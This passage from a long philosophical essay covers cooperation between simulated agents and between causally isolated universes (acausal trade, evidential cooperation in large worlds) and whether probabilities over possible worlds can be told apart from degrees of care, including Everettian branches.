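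Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at some level below. An agent that defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, everyone above it sees the defection and defects too, so the real agents get 1. Defecting is therefore worth $5(1-p) + p$ and cooperating is worth 3, so cooperating is better whenever $p$ is above one half. When $p$ is 0.99, defecting is worth 1.04.

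Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game, with each round counting $p$ times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Results about repeated games therefore also apply here, including the undesirable ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and an agent could also force the other to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten.

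The agents above actually observe what a simulated agent does, so cooperating here doesn't depend on a disputed decision theory, but it does depend on what the agents value. The paper points out that the threat in Elga's story, to torture the duplicate unless it surrenders, would have no effect on agents that care only about the real world. The threat would influence an agent that cared only about its own level, but that agent would have no reason to cooperate for the sake of the real players.

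The agents must also be unable to tell that they are simulated, which is easy to arrange if the task is simple. For example, Alice and Bob might each be willing to give a lot to a charity if the other does too. Each could write a program that reads the donations made at the levels below and outputs a number, and a trusted third party could run the programs inside one another and donate what the top level outputs. The programs receive only numbers, so they can't tell which level they are on. If the agents instead had to make the donations themselves from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build a convincing copy of each bank's website.

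## Cooperation between universes that cannot communicate

Kovarik and colleagues' agents cooperate because each can see what the simulated agents below it did. Some decision theorists think that civilisations could cooperate even if their universes never exchange a signal. Suppose one civilisation wants a distant universe to contain more music, and a civilisation there wants the first one's universe to contain less suffering. Each could do some of what the other wants because it expects the other to do the same. This would be an acausal trade, the kind of deal that Armstrong wanted his AI to refuse.

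"Universe" here means a region of reality that is causally cut off from the others. It may have its own space and laws, or just be too far away for any signal to arrive. An agent's home world is the region it lives in.

Predicting a trading partner can lead to a loop. If each agent will cooperate only if the other does, the first has to work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do, and so on. Two computer programs that know each other's code can escape the loop by looking for a proof. Let $x$ be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let $\Box x$ mean that $x$ has a proof. Each program cooperates if it can prove $\Box x \to x$, that is, if it can prove that $x$ is true if $x$ has a proof. The programs then cooperate, for the following reasons:

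1. If $x$ has a proof, so does $\Box x \to x$, because an "if" statement follows from its second half.
2. If $\Box x \to x$ has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so $x$ is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove $\Box x \to x$, so both programs do find a proof, and they cooperate.

This applies a result in logic called Payor's lemma. If one of the programs always defects, the other finds no proof and defects too. But civilisations that can't communicate don't know each other's code, and would have to infer from theory what kinds of agent exist elsewhere.

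### Agents who reason alike

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposes a method that doesn't require detailed models of anyone. It starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply "C" or "D" without talking to the others. In Oesterheld's version, each "C" earns the other 19 people \$2 apiece, and each "D" earns its sender \$5. Whatever the others do, each person gets \$5 more by replying "D". But everybody gets \$38 if all reply "C" and only \$5 if all reply "D".

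Now suppose the letter adds that all twenty people think about such problems in much the same way. Your decision to reply "C" is then evidence that the others will too. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason *superrationality*. Oesterheld argues that we are in a similar position with distant civilisations. If reality is big enough, it contains many agents who reason about this problem as we do but want different things. If we promote their values where we live, that is evidence that they promote ours where they live.

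The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published the paper, now calls the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. According to CLR's *Overview* of the research, this work is not one of the centre's current priorities.

Cooperation can benefit everyone because the first efforts towards a goal often achieve the most. In one of Oesterheld's examples, you care only about reducing suffering, but there is very little suffering left where you live. You could reduce it a bit more, which is worth 1 to you, or create a happy and artistic society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who want such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering. If each of you does what the other wants, you both get much more of what you want.

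### What an agent has to care about

To see why terminal concern is necessary, take two agents in separate universes whose choices always match. If they don't cooperate, each makes 10 units of what it values in its own universe. If they cooperate, each makes 6 units for itself and 6 for the other's values, all in its own universe. Let $k$ be the weight an agent gives to a unit of what it values in the other universe, compared with a unit at home. Cooperating is then worth $6 + 6k$ to it, and not cooperating is worth 10, so it gains only if

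$$6 + 6k > 10,$$

which means that $k$ must be above 2/3. An agent that cares equally about both universes gets 12. An agent that cares only about home has a $k$ of zero and gets 6, so it refuses. It can agree that their choices match and that its partner would keep the bargain, but its partner's 6 units are in a place where nothing matters to it.

Those 6 units have no indirect value either, since they have no effect on the agent's home. The precondition therefore concerns what the agent wants for itself in the other universe. It doesn't need to value its partner's goals. Oesterheld compares someone who cooperates in this way to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. The egoist acts on new goals because this serves the old ones. (The comparison isn't exact, because the Spanish authorities could cause the egoist harm.)

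Oesterheld says that agents must care about other parts of the multiverse to take part in this cooperation, and he expects that some won't. People in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but most give little to distant strangers. He also imagines the Namuhs, a clever species in a universe with slightly different laws of physics. They understand this sort of cooperation very well but care only about Namuhs. Since Namuhs couldn't exist in our universe, we can't do anything for them. If they cared about every conscious being, we could help them by treating each other well.

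A single number $k$ may be too simple, because people want different things at different distances. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who favours legalising cannabis but would be uncomfortable if their daughter started smoking it. He calls what we want for remote places our *far values*, and argues that distant partners should try to satisfy only these. For example, a person might want their own language to survive at home and want people everywhere to be free from pain. Their $k$ would be zero for the survival of the language and perhaps 1 for relief from pain, so a distant partner could offer them only relief from pain.

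Cooperation also requires something to gain. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel the queen makes into staples can't become paperclips, so she gains nothing by cooperating, even if she cares equally about paperclips in both universes.

### A partner who runs simulations

An agent that cares only about home might accept a different kind of deal. Suppose the partner simulates the agent many times and rewards each simulated agent that makes 6 units for itself and 6 for the partner's values. The reward is 20 more units of whatever the agent wants, delivered inside the simulation. Whether the agent is real or simulated, it loses 4 units by accepting, but if it is simulated, it also gets the reward. With a credence of $q$ that it is in such a simulation, it should accept if

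$$20q > 4,$$

which holds when $q$ is above 0.2. The reason is an indirect one, since the partner's decision to pay would affect the level where the agent lives.

The agent has to believe that a partner like this exists, that the partner runs enough simulations, and that it rewards simulated agents for cooperating. Under Bostrom's indifference principle, one simulation for every four real agents in the same situation would give a $q$ of 0.2. The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is simulated, and must value goods in a simulation if it lives in one. If it values only goods in an unsimulated world, it refuses to cooperate, like the AI that Nelson's simulators could not deter.

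The partner has to care about what happens in the real agent's universe for its own sake. It uses its own resources to run the simulations and provide the rewards, and all it gets is 6 units in a universe that never affects its own. Civilisations that try to skew another universe's predictions and the buyers of information in Davidson's proposal need the same kind of motive.

The partner also needs a non-causal reason to run the simulations. Nobody in the agent's universe can read a promise made in the partner's universe, whereas Nelson's AI could read the promise that people had made. The real agent forms its credence by reasoning about what partners would do, and running the simulations doesn't change that credence. A partner that uses causal decision theory would therefore save its resources by not running them. If the agent thinks most potential partners reason causally, it should expect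 few simulations, and $q$ may well be too low for it to accept.

### Norms and single deals

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, thinks people pay too much attention to single deals between civilisations that simulate each other. Simulating a civilisation that is simulating you takes a huge amount of computation. Each side could instead write a proof or an argument about the other, like the proof such programs use, which takes only a few lines.

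Critch also thinks it is inefficient to look for one partner and find out what it wants. A civilisation could do better by producing what a great many others value, since all of them might then reward it. Besides trading, civilisations can settle on norms and refuse some kinds of trade to discourage them. Each can ask what the others would conclude if they were all asking the same question. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for centuries.

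Critch expects norms about respecting boundaries to be especially common, because boundaries are so widespread that he thinks many civilisations would develop such norms independently. Cells have membranes, people have skin, gardens have fences and countries have borders, and in each case one can ask whether whatever is inside has agreed to let something in. On a cosmic scale, such norms might require visitors from another planet to get our consent before landing. But he doesn't think the norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

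Broad norms plausibly matter more than single deals, because a norm doesn't require anyone to identify a partner. The case for boundaries in particular is weaker, since all the examples come from one planet. A reader asked why civilisations wouldn't work out exactly what they value and then agree to maximise some combination of their values. Critch replied that they would first have to decide how to combine their values, and how to deal with a civilisation that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. In his view, these are also questions about boundaries. His reply shows that some rules must be in place before civilisations can combine their values, but those rules might have little to do with consent or privacy.

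Agents that care only about their own world can also have reason to follow norms if some other civilisations can reach them. Suppose that an agent's staying out of others' territory is evidence that approaching visitors will stay out of its own. The agent then has an evidential reason to respect boundaries, because the visitors' restraint would affect its world. If nobody can ever reach the agent, it gains nothing it wants from following the norm.

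### Unknown partners

Nobody has met a partner in another universe or knows what one would want. Oesterheld argues that this doesn't justify ignoring their values and pursuing our own, because we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth already disagree about what matters, so whatever you value, other values are probably about as common here. Someone trying to serve the whole group of cooperators therefore has no reason to assume that their own values are the most widespread.

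This shows that our values have no special claim, but we still need to know which other values to promote. Human values may be fragile, meaning that a small omission ruins the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is a mind that understands everything people want except their dislike of boredom, and so repeats one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this future would still be much better than one full of suffering. We also don't have to satisfy one particular species. If we get a species' values slightly wrong, the result will still suit some other agents if distant agents' values are spread fairly evenly over some range, but it may suit nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters.

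Surveys provide a little evidence about what people want for remote places. Bain and colleagues asked people what society would be like in 2050 if, for example, marijuana became legal or climate change were halted. Only the belief that a policy would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted support for it. Oesterheld suggests that other evolved species may think about distant things in a similarly abstract way. This extrapolates far from surveys of one species, and he notes that many potential partners could be artificial minds, which might want something else entirely. He therefore recommends actions that don't depend on knowing much about partners' values, such as making sure our better-informed descendants will be willing to cooperate.

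Ignorance also makes it hard to find someone who can repay us, but Oesterheld argues that we don't need to. Among three agents who reason alike, A might be able to help only B, B only C, and C only A. If A helps B, that is evidence that C will help A, even though B can't do anything for A.

Even partners who know each other's values have to settle on the same bargain without discussing it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two agents, Alice, who has 10 units of resources, and Bob, who has 5. Each unit that either agent spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so $y$ units that either agent spends on it are worth $\sqrt{2y}$ to him.

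| Units each spends on Bob's goal | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation (Alice 0, Bob 5) | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 |

Both bargains are better for both agents than no cooperation, but Alice prefers one and Bob the other. If each follows the bargain it prefers, they will spend different amounts and waste part of the gain. Treutlein suggests they might both think of a well-known answer from game theory, the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of their gains. Each would then spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal. But with more than two agents, this solution can be unstable because some of them may do better by cooperating only with each other.

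The gains also shrink quickly if agents doubt that partners with different values exist. Suppose that there are two value systems and many universes, each containing one agent with 1 unit of resources, and that spending $y$ units on a value system in any universe is worth $\sqrt{y}$ to those who hold it. Let $p$ be each agent's credence that any given other agent holds the other value system. The best common policy then gives these results:

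| Credence $p$ | Share given to the other value system | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When $p$ is small, halving it divides the gain by about four. An agent that doubts it has partners gives them less, and also expects less from them because they have the same doubts. Armstrong called this a "double decrease". Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic, because the first units given to the other value system then do even more good.

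### How strong must the correlation be?

The threshold of 2/3 assumed that both agents' choices match perfectly. With only two agents, cooperation soon stops being worthwhile as the correlation weakens. If cooperating makes your partner only 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, you expect to gain $3k$ but you lose 4, so cooperating is a net loss even when $k$ is 1.

Oesterheld replies that there are probably so many agents that weak correlations are enough. If a billion of them are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate when you do, you should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if you cooperate. He also argues that if the agents decide mostly independently, some of them will almost certainly cooperate, just as someone who draws enough balls from a box in which one in a thousand is blue will almost certainly draw some blue ones. He therefore denies that cooperating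 is like betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

But large numbers don't settle whether to cooperate, because some of those agents share your values. If you cooperate, they become more likely to cooperate too, and so to spend less on what you all want. Suppose that a million other agents share your values and a million hold the other value system. Each has the same options as before, producing either 10 units for their own values or 6 for each value system. If your cooperation makes each of the two million agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you gain 60,000 remote units from those with different values, lose 40,000 from those who share yours, and lose 4 units at home. In the table, "rise" means the increase in an agent's chance of cooperating if you do.

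| Rise for agents who share your values | Rise for the others | Net value of cooperating | Cooperate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | $20{,}000k - 4$ | $k$ is above 0.0002 |
| 0.01 points | 0.01 points | $200k - 4$ | $k$ is above 0.02 |
| 1 point | 0.7 points | $2{,}000k - 4$ | $k$ is above 0.002 |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | $-10{,}000k - 4$ | never |

An agent that cares very slightly about each remote unit may now have reason to cooperate, because there are so many of those units. This does not follow if its concern for remote places has a low upper limit. An agent with a $k$ of zero still loses 4 units in every row. If an agent's choice is much better evidence about agents who share its values than about agents who don't, cooperating is a mistake however many agents there are.

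Nobody knows how these two correlations compare. Oesterheld thinks values have little to do with how someone reasons about decisions, since people who use evidential decision theory can want almost anything. That supports the first two rows. However, someone who shares your values may have come to them by a similar route and resemble you in other ways.

One agent's choice to cooperate could even make it less likely that some others cooperate. Oesterheld considers this improbable, and points out that negative correlations can't be common in a large group. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Cat, then Ann and Cat always do the same thing.

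Evidence from experiments on people is mixed. When Hofstadter ran his game with friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, and several of the 6 gave other reasons for cooperating. In Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma experiments, people defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they didn't know. We would expect this if some people treat their own choice as evidence about a choice they haven't yet seen, though Oesterheld says the standard explanation is irrationality. He suspects people rarely have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life, so the choices of anyone who takes the argument seriously may not correlate much with the average person's.

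Even estimating a correlation is difficult, because to predict what a similar mind would do if you cooperated, you have to consider how it responds to its own estimate of what you would do. Treutlein argues that an agent must therefore make some of its choices while still forming these beliefs, as in acausal trade, and sees no principled distinction between acausal trade and this kind of cooperation. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, said this was connected to some of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

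### The causal theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist can accept all these correlations and still refuse to cooperate, because refusing leaves them with 10 units at home instead of 6, whatever distant agents do. The same reasoning leads them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between people who think alike is a version of that problem.

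Oesterheld says this cooperation is unlike giving up smoking to get good news about one's genes, because the choices of similar agents can be linked without a common cause like the gene. If two computers run the same program on the same input, they must give the same output, so one output logically determines the other. This difference is real, and some decision theories treat the two cases differently because of it. But it doesn't answer the causal theorist, whose objection is that one choice doesn't cause the other, whether or not they share a common cause.

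No experiment could settle the dispute, because it is about what would have followed from a choice that nobody made. If you and your twin both cooperate, the causal theorist will say that your twin would have cooperated anyway and that you could have had more by defecting. When the two sides are in distant universes, nobody can even observe whether both cooperated.

Oesterheld argues that causal theorists should accept a limited version of his conclusion. They have a causal reason to commit now to cooperating with future copies of themselves, because the commitment affects what those copies do. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, so each of us will have an enormous number of near-copies. But most of them would share our values, at least at first, so there would be less to gain from trading with them than with strangers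 with different values.

Someone who is unsure about decision theory might accept a wager. With a $k$ of 0.1 and the first row of the last table, cooperating is worth 1,996 under evidential decision theory and −4 under causal decision theory. With a credence of 1 per cent in the evidential theory, the weighted average is 0.01 × 1,996 − 0.99 × 4 = 16, which favours cooperating. Treutlein mentions that any credence above zero might be enough if there are enough agents. The calculation assumes that the two theories' values can be put on one scale, so that a theory with higher stakes has more influence on the result. A causal theorist can reject that assumption, since it would allow an almost certainly false theory to determine choices just because more things count as consequences under it. If an agent cares only about its own universe, cooperating is worth −4 under both theories, so the wager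 gives it no reason to cooperate, whatever its credences are.

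## Whether beliefs about worlds can be told apart from care for them

An agent deciding whether to cooperate with another universe multiplies its credence that partners exist there by how much it cares about what they would produce. The credence and the care seem to be separate facts about the agent, but only their product affects the decision, and some people doubt that they are separate. If those people are right, it isn't clear what it means to care about another world only because one *believes* that it affects one's own.

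A world here is a complete history of everything, one that the agent cannot rule out. Part of the dispute is whether only one of these histories is real.

### Four readings of a probability

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, and asks what the weights mean. It considers four answers:

1. Only one world is real, and a world's weight is your credence that it is the real one.
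2. All the worlds are real, and the weight is your credence that you are in that one.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weight is how real that world is.
4. All the worlds are real, and the weight is how much you care about that one.

Dai's main complaint is that the weights seem arbitrary. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, anyone who inspected the universal prior could work out which universal machine defined it, and an ignorant agent can't know which machine to use. Saying that evolution gave us sensible starting weights doesn't solve the problem, because evolution needed starting weights too.

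The fourth reading is also arbitrary, but people are allowed to care about whatever they like. Dai leaned towards it for that reason, while admitting that it might only add another hard problem to those we already have about values. It also suits updateless choice, in which an agent keeps its original weights whatever it observes. That would be strange if the weights were beliefs, but not if they were degrees of care.

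### What choices leave open

The weights and the utilities cannot both be read off from what an agent chooses. To prove this, let $p(w)$ be the weight of world $w$, and $u(a,w)$ the utility of that world if the agent does $a$. Assume that the agent's act doesn't change the weights. Expected utility is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_w p(w)\,u(a,w).$$

Now pick any positive number $f(w)$ for each world. Multiply the world's weight by it and divide the world's utilities by it. To make the new weights add up to 1, also divide them all by $Z = \sum_w p(w) f(w)$. (If there are infinitely many worlds, we must choose the factors so that $Z$ is finite.) The new expected utility is

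$$EU'(a) = \sum_w \frac{p(w) f(w)}{Z} \cdot \frac{u(a,w)}{f(w)} = \frac{EU(a)}{Z}.$$

Since $Z$ is the same positive number for every act, the acts keep their order, and the agent makes all the same choices.

Take two people who are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Weight | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, wet world | 0.2 | 5 | −5 |
| First person, dry world | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
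| Second person, wet world | 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Second person, dry world | 0.5 | 8 | 10 |

The first person thinks rain is unlikely. The second thinks it is as likely as not, but cares only a quarter as much about what happens if it rains. For the first, carrying the umbrella is worth 7.4 and leaving it at home is worth 7. For the second, these values are divided by 1.6, giving 4.625 and 4.375. So both carry the umbrella, and they would also agree about every other choice if their utilities always differed in this way. A third person might be certain that a dry world and a rainy world both exist, each containing a copy of that person, and care four times as much about the dry one. The third person would use the same numbers as the first.

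New evidence doesn't separate them either. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Each triples the wet world's weight relative to the dry one's, so their choices still match. Armstrong's realism factor, which makes an AI care less about simulated worlds, relied on this equivalence.

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) describes a theorem that seems to contradict the proof. Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they determine a unique probability for each event. His method compares bets that offer the same prize on different events. Someone who would rather win the prize if it rains than if it stays dry must think rain is more likely.

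But this assumes that the prize is worth the same to them in both cases. In Savage's theorem, each outcome has the same value whichever state of the world brings it about, whereas our second person values everything less if it rains. So we can use the theorem to work out an agent's credences only if we already know that its values don't vary with the state of the world.

David Matolcsi recently gave up on probabilities for philosophical questions, partly because of this kind of problem. He likes to define a probability by the odds at which someone would bet, but the value of money depends on what happens. To find out how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is, we might offer them a choice between ten dollars if it occurs and one dollar if it doesn't. They could think hyperinflation very likely and still choose the one dollar, because ten dollars would buy almost nothing if it occurred.

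So Matolcsi imagines a prize that nothing on Earth can affect, such as a happy planet appearing far away. This works for bets on hyperinflation and rain. But if the bet is on whether we are in a simulation, we have to say whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it. If the bet is on how many alien civilisations exist, another happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has many. For such questions, Matolcsi refuses to give a probability and asks what action or bet is at stake.

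### How this affects indirect value

In the funding example at the start, renewed funding would add 0.4 to the chance that the agent's world survived if the agent was simulated. It would also save jobs in the simulator's universe, which the agent valued for their own sake.

We can describe the same agent as more confident that it is simulated but less concerned about what happens if it is:

| | Original description | New description |
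|---|---|---|
| Credence in being simulated | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of survival if simulated | 100 | 25 |
| Value of the jobs if simulated | 3 | 0.75 |
| Value of the jobs if not simulated | 3 | 3 |
| Indirect value of the funding | 8 | 5 |
| Terminal value of the funding, on average | 3 | 1.875 |

The ratio of indirect to terminal value is 8 to 3 in both descriptions. So we can infer from the agent's choices how its two motives compare, but not how much of its fear of simulators comes from thinking they are likely.

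The change also cannot turn an agent whose concern for the simulators is purely indirect into one that values their happiness for its own sake. Suppose an agent would give up nothing to make the simulators happy if their happiness had no effect on its home world. The gain from making them happy is then zero in each scenario, and it stays zero when divided by any factor.

We should apply the fixed-home test within one dependency hypothesis at a time. We keep fixed whether the agent is simulated and what affects what, and ask whether the agent would give something up for a change elsewhere that leaves its home as it is. Without this restriction, an agent can seem to fail the test only because we moved a factor from its beliefs to its values. In the new description, for example, survival is worth 25 if the agent's world is simulated and 100 if it isn't, so the agent values the same home history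 differently depending on what is elsewhere.

An agent never faces such a choice about a world it cannot affect, so there we would have to rely on what the agent says it cares about.

### Terminal and instrumental beliefs

Scott Garrabrant goes further than Dai. He thinks it is meaningless to say that some whole universes exist and others don't, though it makes sense to say that Paris exists within our own. He explained this in a dialogue about a universe that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life and whose inhabitants are in danger of being wiped out.

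One speaker hopes that the inhabitants of a simulated universe will survive, and still hopes so after hearing that nobody is simulating them any more. But the speaker cares less about them after learning that the rules of their universe take millions of bits to describe. The speaker gives simpler universes more weight because they seem more beautiful and important, and so makes the same decisions as someone who uses the universal prior.

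The other speaker objects that this doesn't give anyone a reason to *expect* an orderly world. The first speaker replies that they prepare for simple things to happen because they care more about what they do in those cases, and asks how that differs from expecting simple things to happen.

If beliefs are a kind of care, it is hard to see how anyone can have a false one. Garrabrant answers with a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Someone who doesn't know it is biased gives heads a probability of 50 per cent. On Garrabrant's view, this means that they care equally about the worlds where it lands heads and those where it lands tails. (It doesn't mean they have no preference about how it lands. It means a dollar is worth as much to them after heads as after tails.)

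They derived this weighting from a more basic preference for simple worlds, in which coins tend to behave as other coins have, and overlooked that Garrabrant had picked this coin to make a point. He calls the 50 per cent an *instrumental belief* because it is supposed to follow from something more basic, and they can be wrong about whether it does. The preference for simplicity is a *terminal belief*, which can't be mistaken in that way because it doesn't rest on anything else.

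Garrabrant treats only uncertainty about which universe you are in as a matter of care. If you are unsure about the 10,000th digit of pi, he thinks your uncertainty is still ordinary uncertainty, because the digit is the same in every universe.

If we care more about simple universes, in proportion to the universal prior's weights, then someone in a universe that takes 20 more bits to describe matters about a million times less. One reader objected that people in complicated universes are no less valuable, and that he would feel bad if he could help them and didn't.

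Dai suggested a way to care about everyone equally, which is to give the same weight to every endless string of bits and treat each string as a program. If the first 100 bits specify a universe and the program ignores the rest, a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the strings produce that universe. A universe that needs 120 bits gets about a millionth of that weight. Simple universes therefore get more weight because they have more copies, and no individual matters less. But someone who wants to be fair to everyone still has to choose a machine to read the strings, which is the same arbitrary choice that made Dai doubt the other readings.

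Treating the weights as care lets people make exceptions. Matolcsi considers the theory that places are more real if they are easier to describe. A civilisation could make itself more real by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because "the civilisation with the largest obelisk" is a short description. Its rivals would have to build larger ones. Matolcsi finds this absurd, and points out that if the weights are degrees of care, he can refuse to care more about people just because they have an obelisk.

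Someone who replied to Matolcsi found it confusing to call any of this "care". They expect the sun to rise tomorrow because they accept certain rules for learning from experience, not because they care more about worlds in which it rises. They think the rules and the caring are different things, even if neither is objective. This seems to describe correctly how people think. The rescaling proof shows only that we can't separate belief from care by looking at an agent's choices, and an agent may know more about its reasons than we can infer from those choices.

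### What causation restores

One reader of Garrabrant's view warned that anyone who confuses belief with care will lose a lot of poker games. Another argued that the two are very different in practice, because almost everything we deal with is causally connected, and that we can swap one for the other only when we compare whole universes that can't interact.

Causation helps tell beliefs apart from care in the simulation case. Suppose the money in the funding example would actually go to a replacement project, which would make the agent's world less likely to survive. Then the agent's indirect value for the funding was a mistake by its own standards, whatever it cares about most.

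The terminal value of 3 that it places on people's jobs can't be a mistake of this kind. The agent may be wrong about whether the funding will keep anyone in work, but that is another error about causes. (If there are moral facts, the agent might also be wrong to value jobs at all. Learning more about what affects what wouldn't show that.)

The agent's credence of 0.2 that it is simulated is harder to classify. If the agent took this number from Bostrom's argument but overestimated how many simulations people like us would run, it has an instrumental belief that better information could correct. An announcement from the simulators would also change its credence. But two people who agree on all the evidence might still have different credences because they started with different weights, and they couldn't use a causal link to the simulator to work out whose starting weights were right.

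*Caring about possible people in far Worlds* suggests a more drastic use of causation. We used to think that something had to exist to matter, but if every possible world exists, that requirement rules nothing out. The post also denies that the relative weights of worlds could be what matters instead. It therefore leans towards a causal approach to morality, but calls this "an opinion, not a conclusion".

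Ignoring worlds that can't affect us would leave much of the problem unsolved, because we would still need to weigh the different ways our own world might be, such as whether it is simulated. It would also change what many people value, since some of them care about people who will never affect them.

### Branches of a quantum measurement

In quantum mechanics, the weights come from physics. When a physicist measures whether a particle's spin is up or down, the theory usually gives only a probability for each result. On the many-worlds (or Everett) interpretation, both results occur, each in a branch with its own version of the physicist. Each branch has a number called its *amplitude*, and the square of the amplitude's size equals what physicists ordinarily call the probability of that result. But if both results are certain to occur, it isn't obvious what this is the probability of.

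Greaves proposes that Alice care about each of her successors in proportion to the squared amplitude of that successor's branch. Alice needs some way to weigh her successors' interests against each other, and Greaves argues that this weight doesn't have to measure anyone's uncertainty. Before the measurement, Alice knows that one successor will see "up" and the other will see "down", so she has nothing left to be unsure about.

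This builds on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is the existence of later people who are suitably similar and causally connected to you. If caring about your future has only ever meant caring about such people, you can care about several futures at once.

In Greaves's example, you can sign a form before a measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor will get chocolate. Suppose the olives are worth −8 and the chocolate 4, and the spin-up and spin-down branches have weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Signing is worth 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 4 = 1, so you should sign. If you cared equally about both successors, signing would be worth −2, and you should refuse.

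The same weights may help explain how experiments can support the theory. If every result occurs somewhere, any result we observe seems to fit the theory. Greaves replies that degrees of care can replace probabilities here too. Someone who cares about a branch to degree $p$ will accept the same bets as someone who gives that result a probability of $p$. If they then revise their confidence in the theory by anything but the usual rule, a bookmaker can offer them bets that lose money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who refuses to change their confidence at all.

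David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that a rational person must weight branches by their squared amplitudes. They first show that branches of equal amplitude should count equally. If two results have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the measurement can then be treated as one with three equally weighted results, two of which bring the prize for the first result. The general rule follows from cases like this.

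But the proof assumes that you don't mind how the physicists carry out a measurement, as long as they measure the same quantity on the same kind of particle and give the same prizes. Greaves thinks this assumption is hard to justify if all of your successors are real and you aren't uncertain about anything. She would instead accept the rule about squared amplitudes as a basic principle. The physics then determines each branch's weight, but you need a further principle to conclude that you should care about the branches in proportion to their weights.

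The philosopher Huw Price objects that having several real successors differs from being unsure which future you will have, because you might care how the successors fare compared with each other. Suppose you would most like to give a prize to both of two successors, but would rather give it to neither than to only one, because you think it unfair to leave one out. No way of valuing the branches separately can represent these preferences, because whether you want one successor to have a prize depends on whether the other has one.

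Anyone who insists on adding up weighted branches must call this preference irrational, which would be hard to defend if we don't think it irrational to want fairness between two living people. Greaves's proposal may still describe a sensible way to care about one's successors, but Price's objection makes it doubtful that everyone must care in that way.

Both branches are part of Alice's future when she chooses. If we count any place where her life continues as part of her home world, her concern for both successors is concern for her home world. Unlike Lewis's worlds, the branches share a past, and she can affect both before the measurement.

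Once the two Alices have separated, they can no longer affect each other. If the Alice who saw "up" goes on hoping that the one who saw "down" is well, she values something in another world for its own sake, because nothing that happens to the other Alice from then on has any indirect value for her.

### If branches could send signals

This isolation depends on the equations of quantum mechanics being *linear*. Roughly, this means that each part of a quantum state changes as it would if the other parts were absent. So after a measurement, what happens in the "up" branch makes no practical difference in the "down" branch.

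In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a way to add small nonlinear terms to quantum mechanics so that experiments could test whether it is exactly linear. In 1991 Joseph Polchinski showed that such terms would generally allow people to send signals faster than light, and that changing the theory to prevent this would allow people in different branches to communicate.

Suppose Alice measures a particle's spin. The Alice who sees "up" either turns her particle over or leaves it alone. In a linear theory, her choice has no effect on the particle in the "down" branch. In a suitable nonlinear theory, the particle's behaviour in each branch depends on the whole quantum state, including the part that describes the other branch. The Alice who sees "down" could therefore measure her particle again and learn something about what the other Alice did.

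Events in the other branch would then have indirect value. Suppose the two Alices agreed before the measurement that the one who saw "up" would take a risky medicine and signal whether it was safe. Suppose also that the Alice who saw "down" has a credence of 0.001 that signals between branches are possible, and that a warning would be worth 50 to her. The other Alice's decision to send one is then worth 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 to her, even if she doesn't care what happens to the Alice who took the medicine.

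Physicists can test directly whether other branches affect ours. For example, they can measure a quantum bit and switch on a voltage only if the result is 1. If the result is 0, they look for a trace of the voltage that their counterparts in the other branch switched on. Searches for such nonlinear effects have so far found none, so there is no evidence that other branches have any indirect value for us.

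A signal would also give us evidence that the other branch was real. At present, someone can say that other branches are only a useful part of the mathematics, and no message from them will prove otherwise. If Alice received accurate reports of a medicine that nobody in her own branch had taken, that view would be much harder to defend. She would still have to decide how much to care about the person who had taken it.

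### The charge of wishful thinking

A critic commenting on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that if the weights on worlds are only degrees of care, people may seem free to believe whatever they like. On the usual scientific picture, the world can do horrible things to us, including kill us, and the critic asked why we shouldn't instead adopt weights on which everything turns out as we want.

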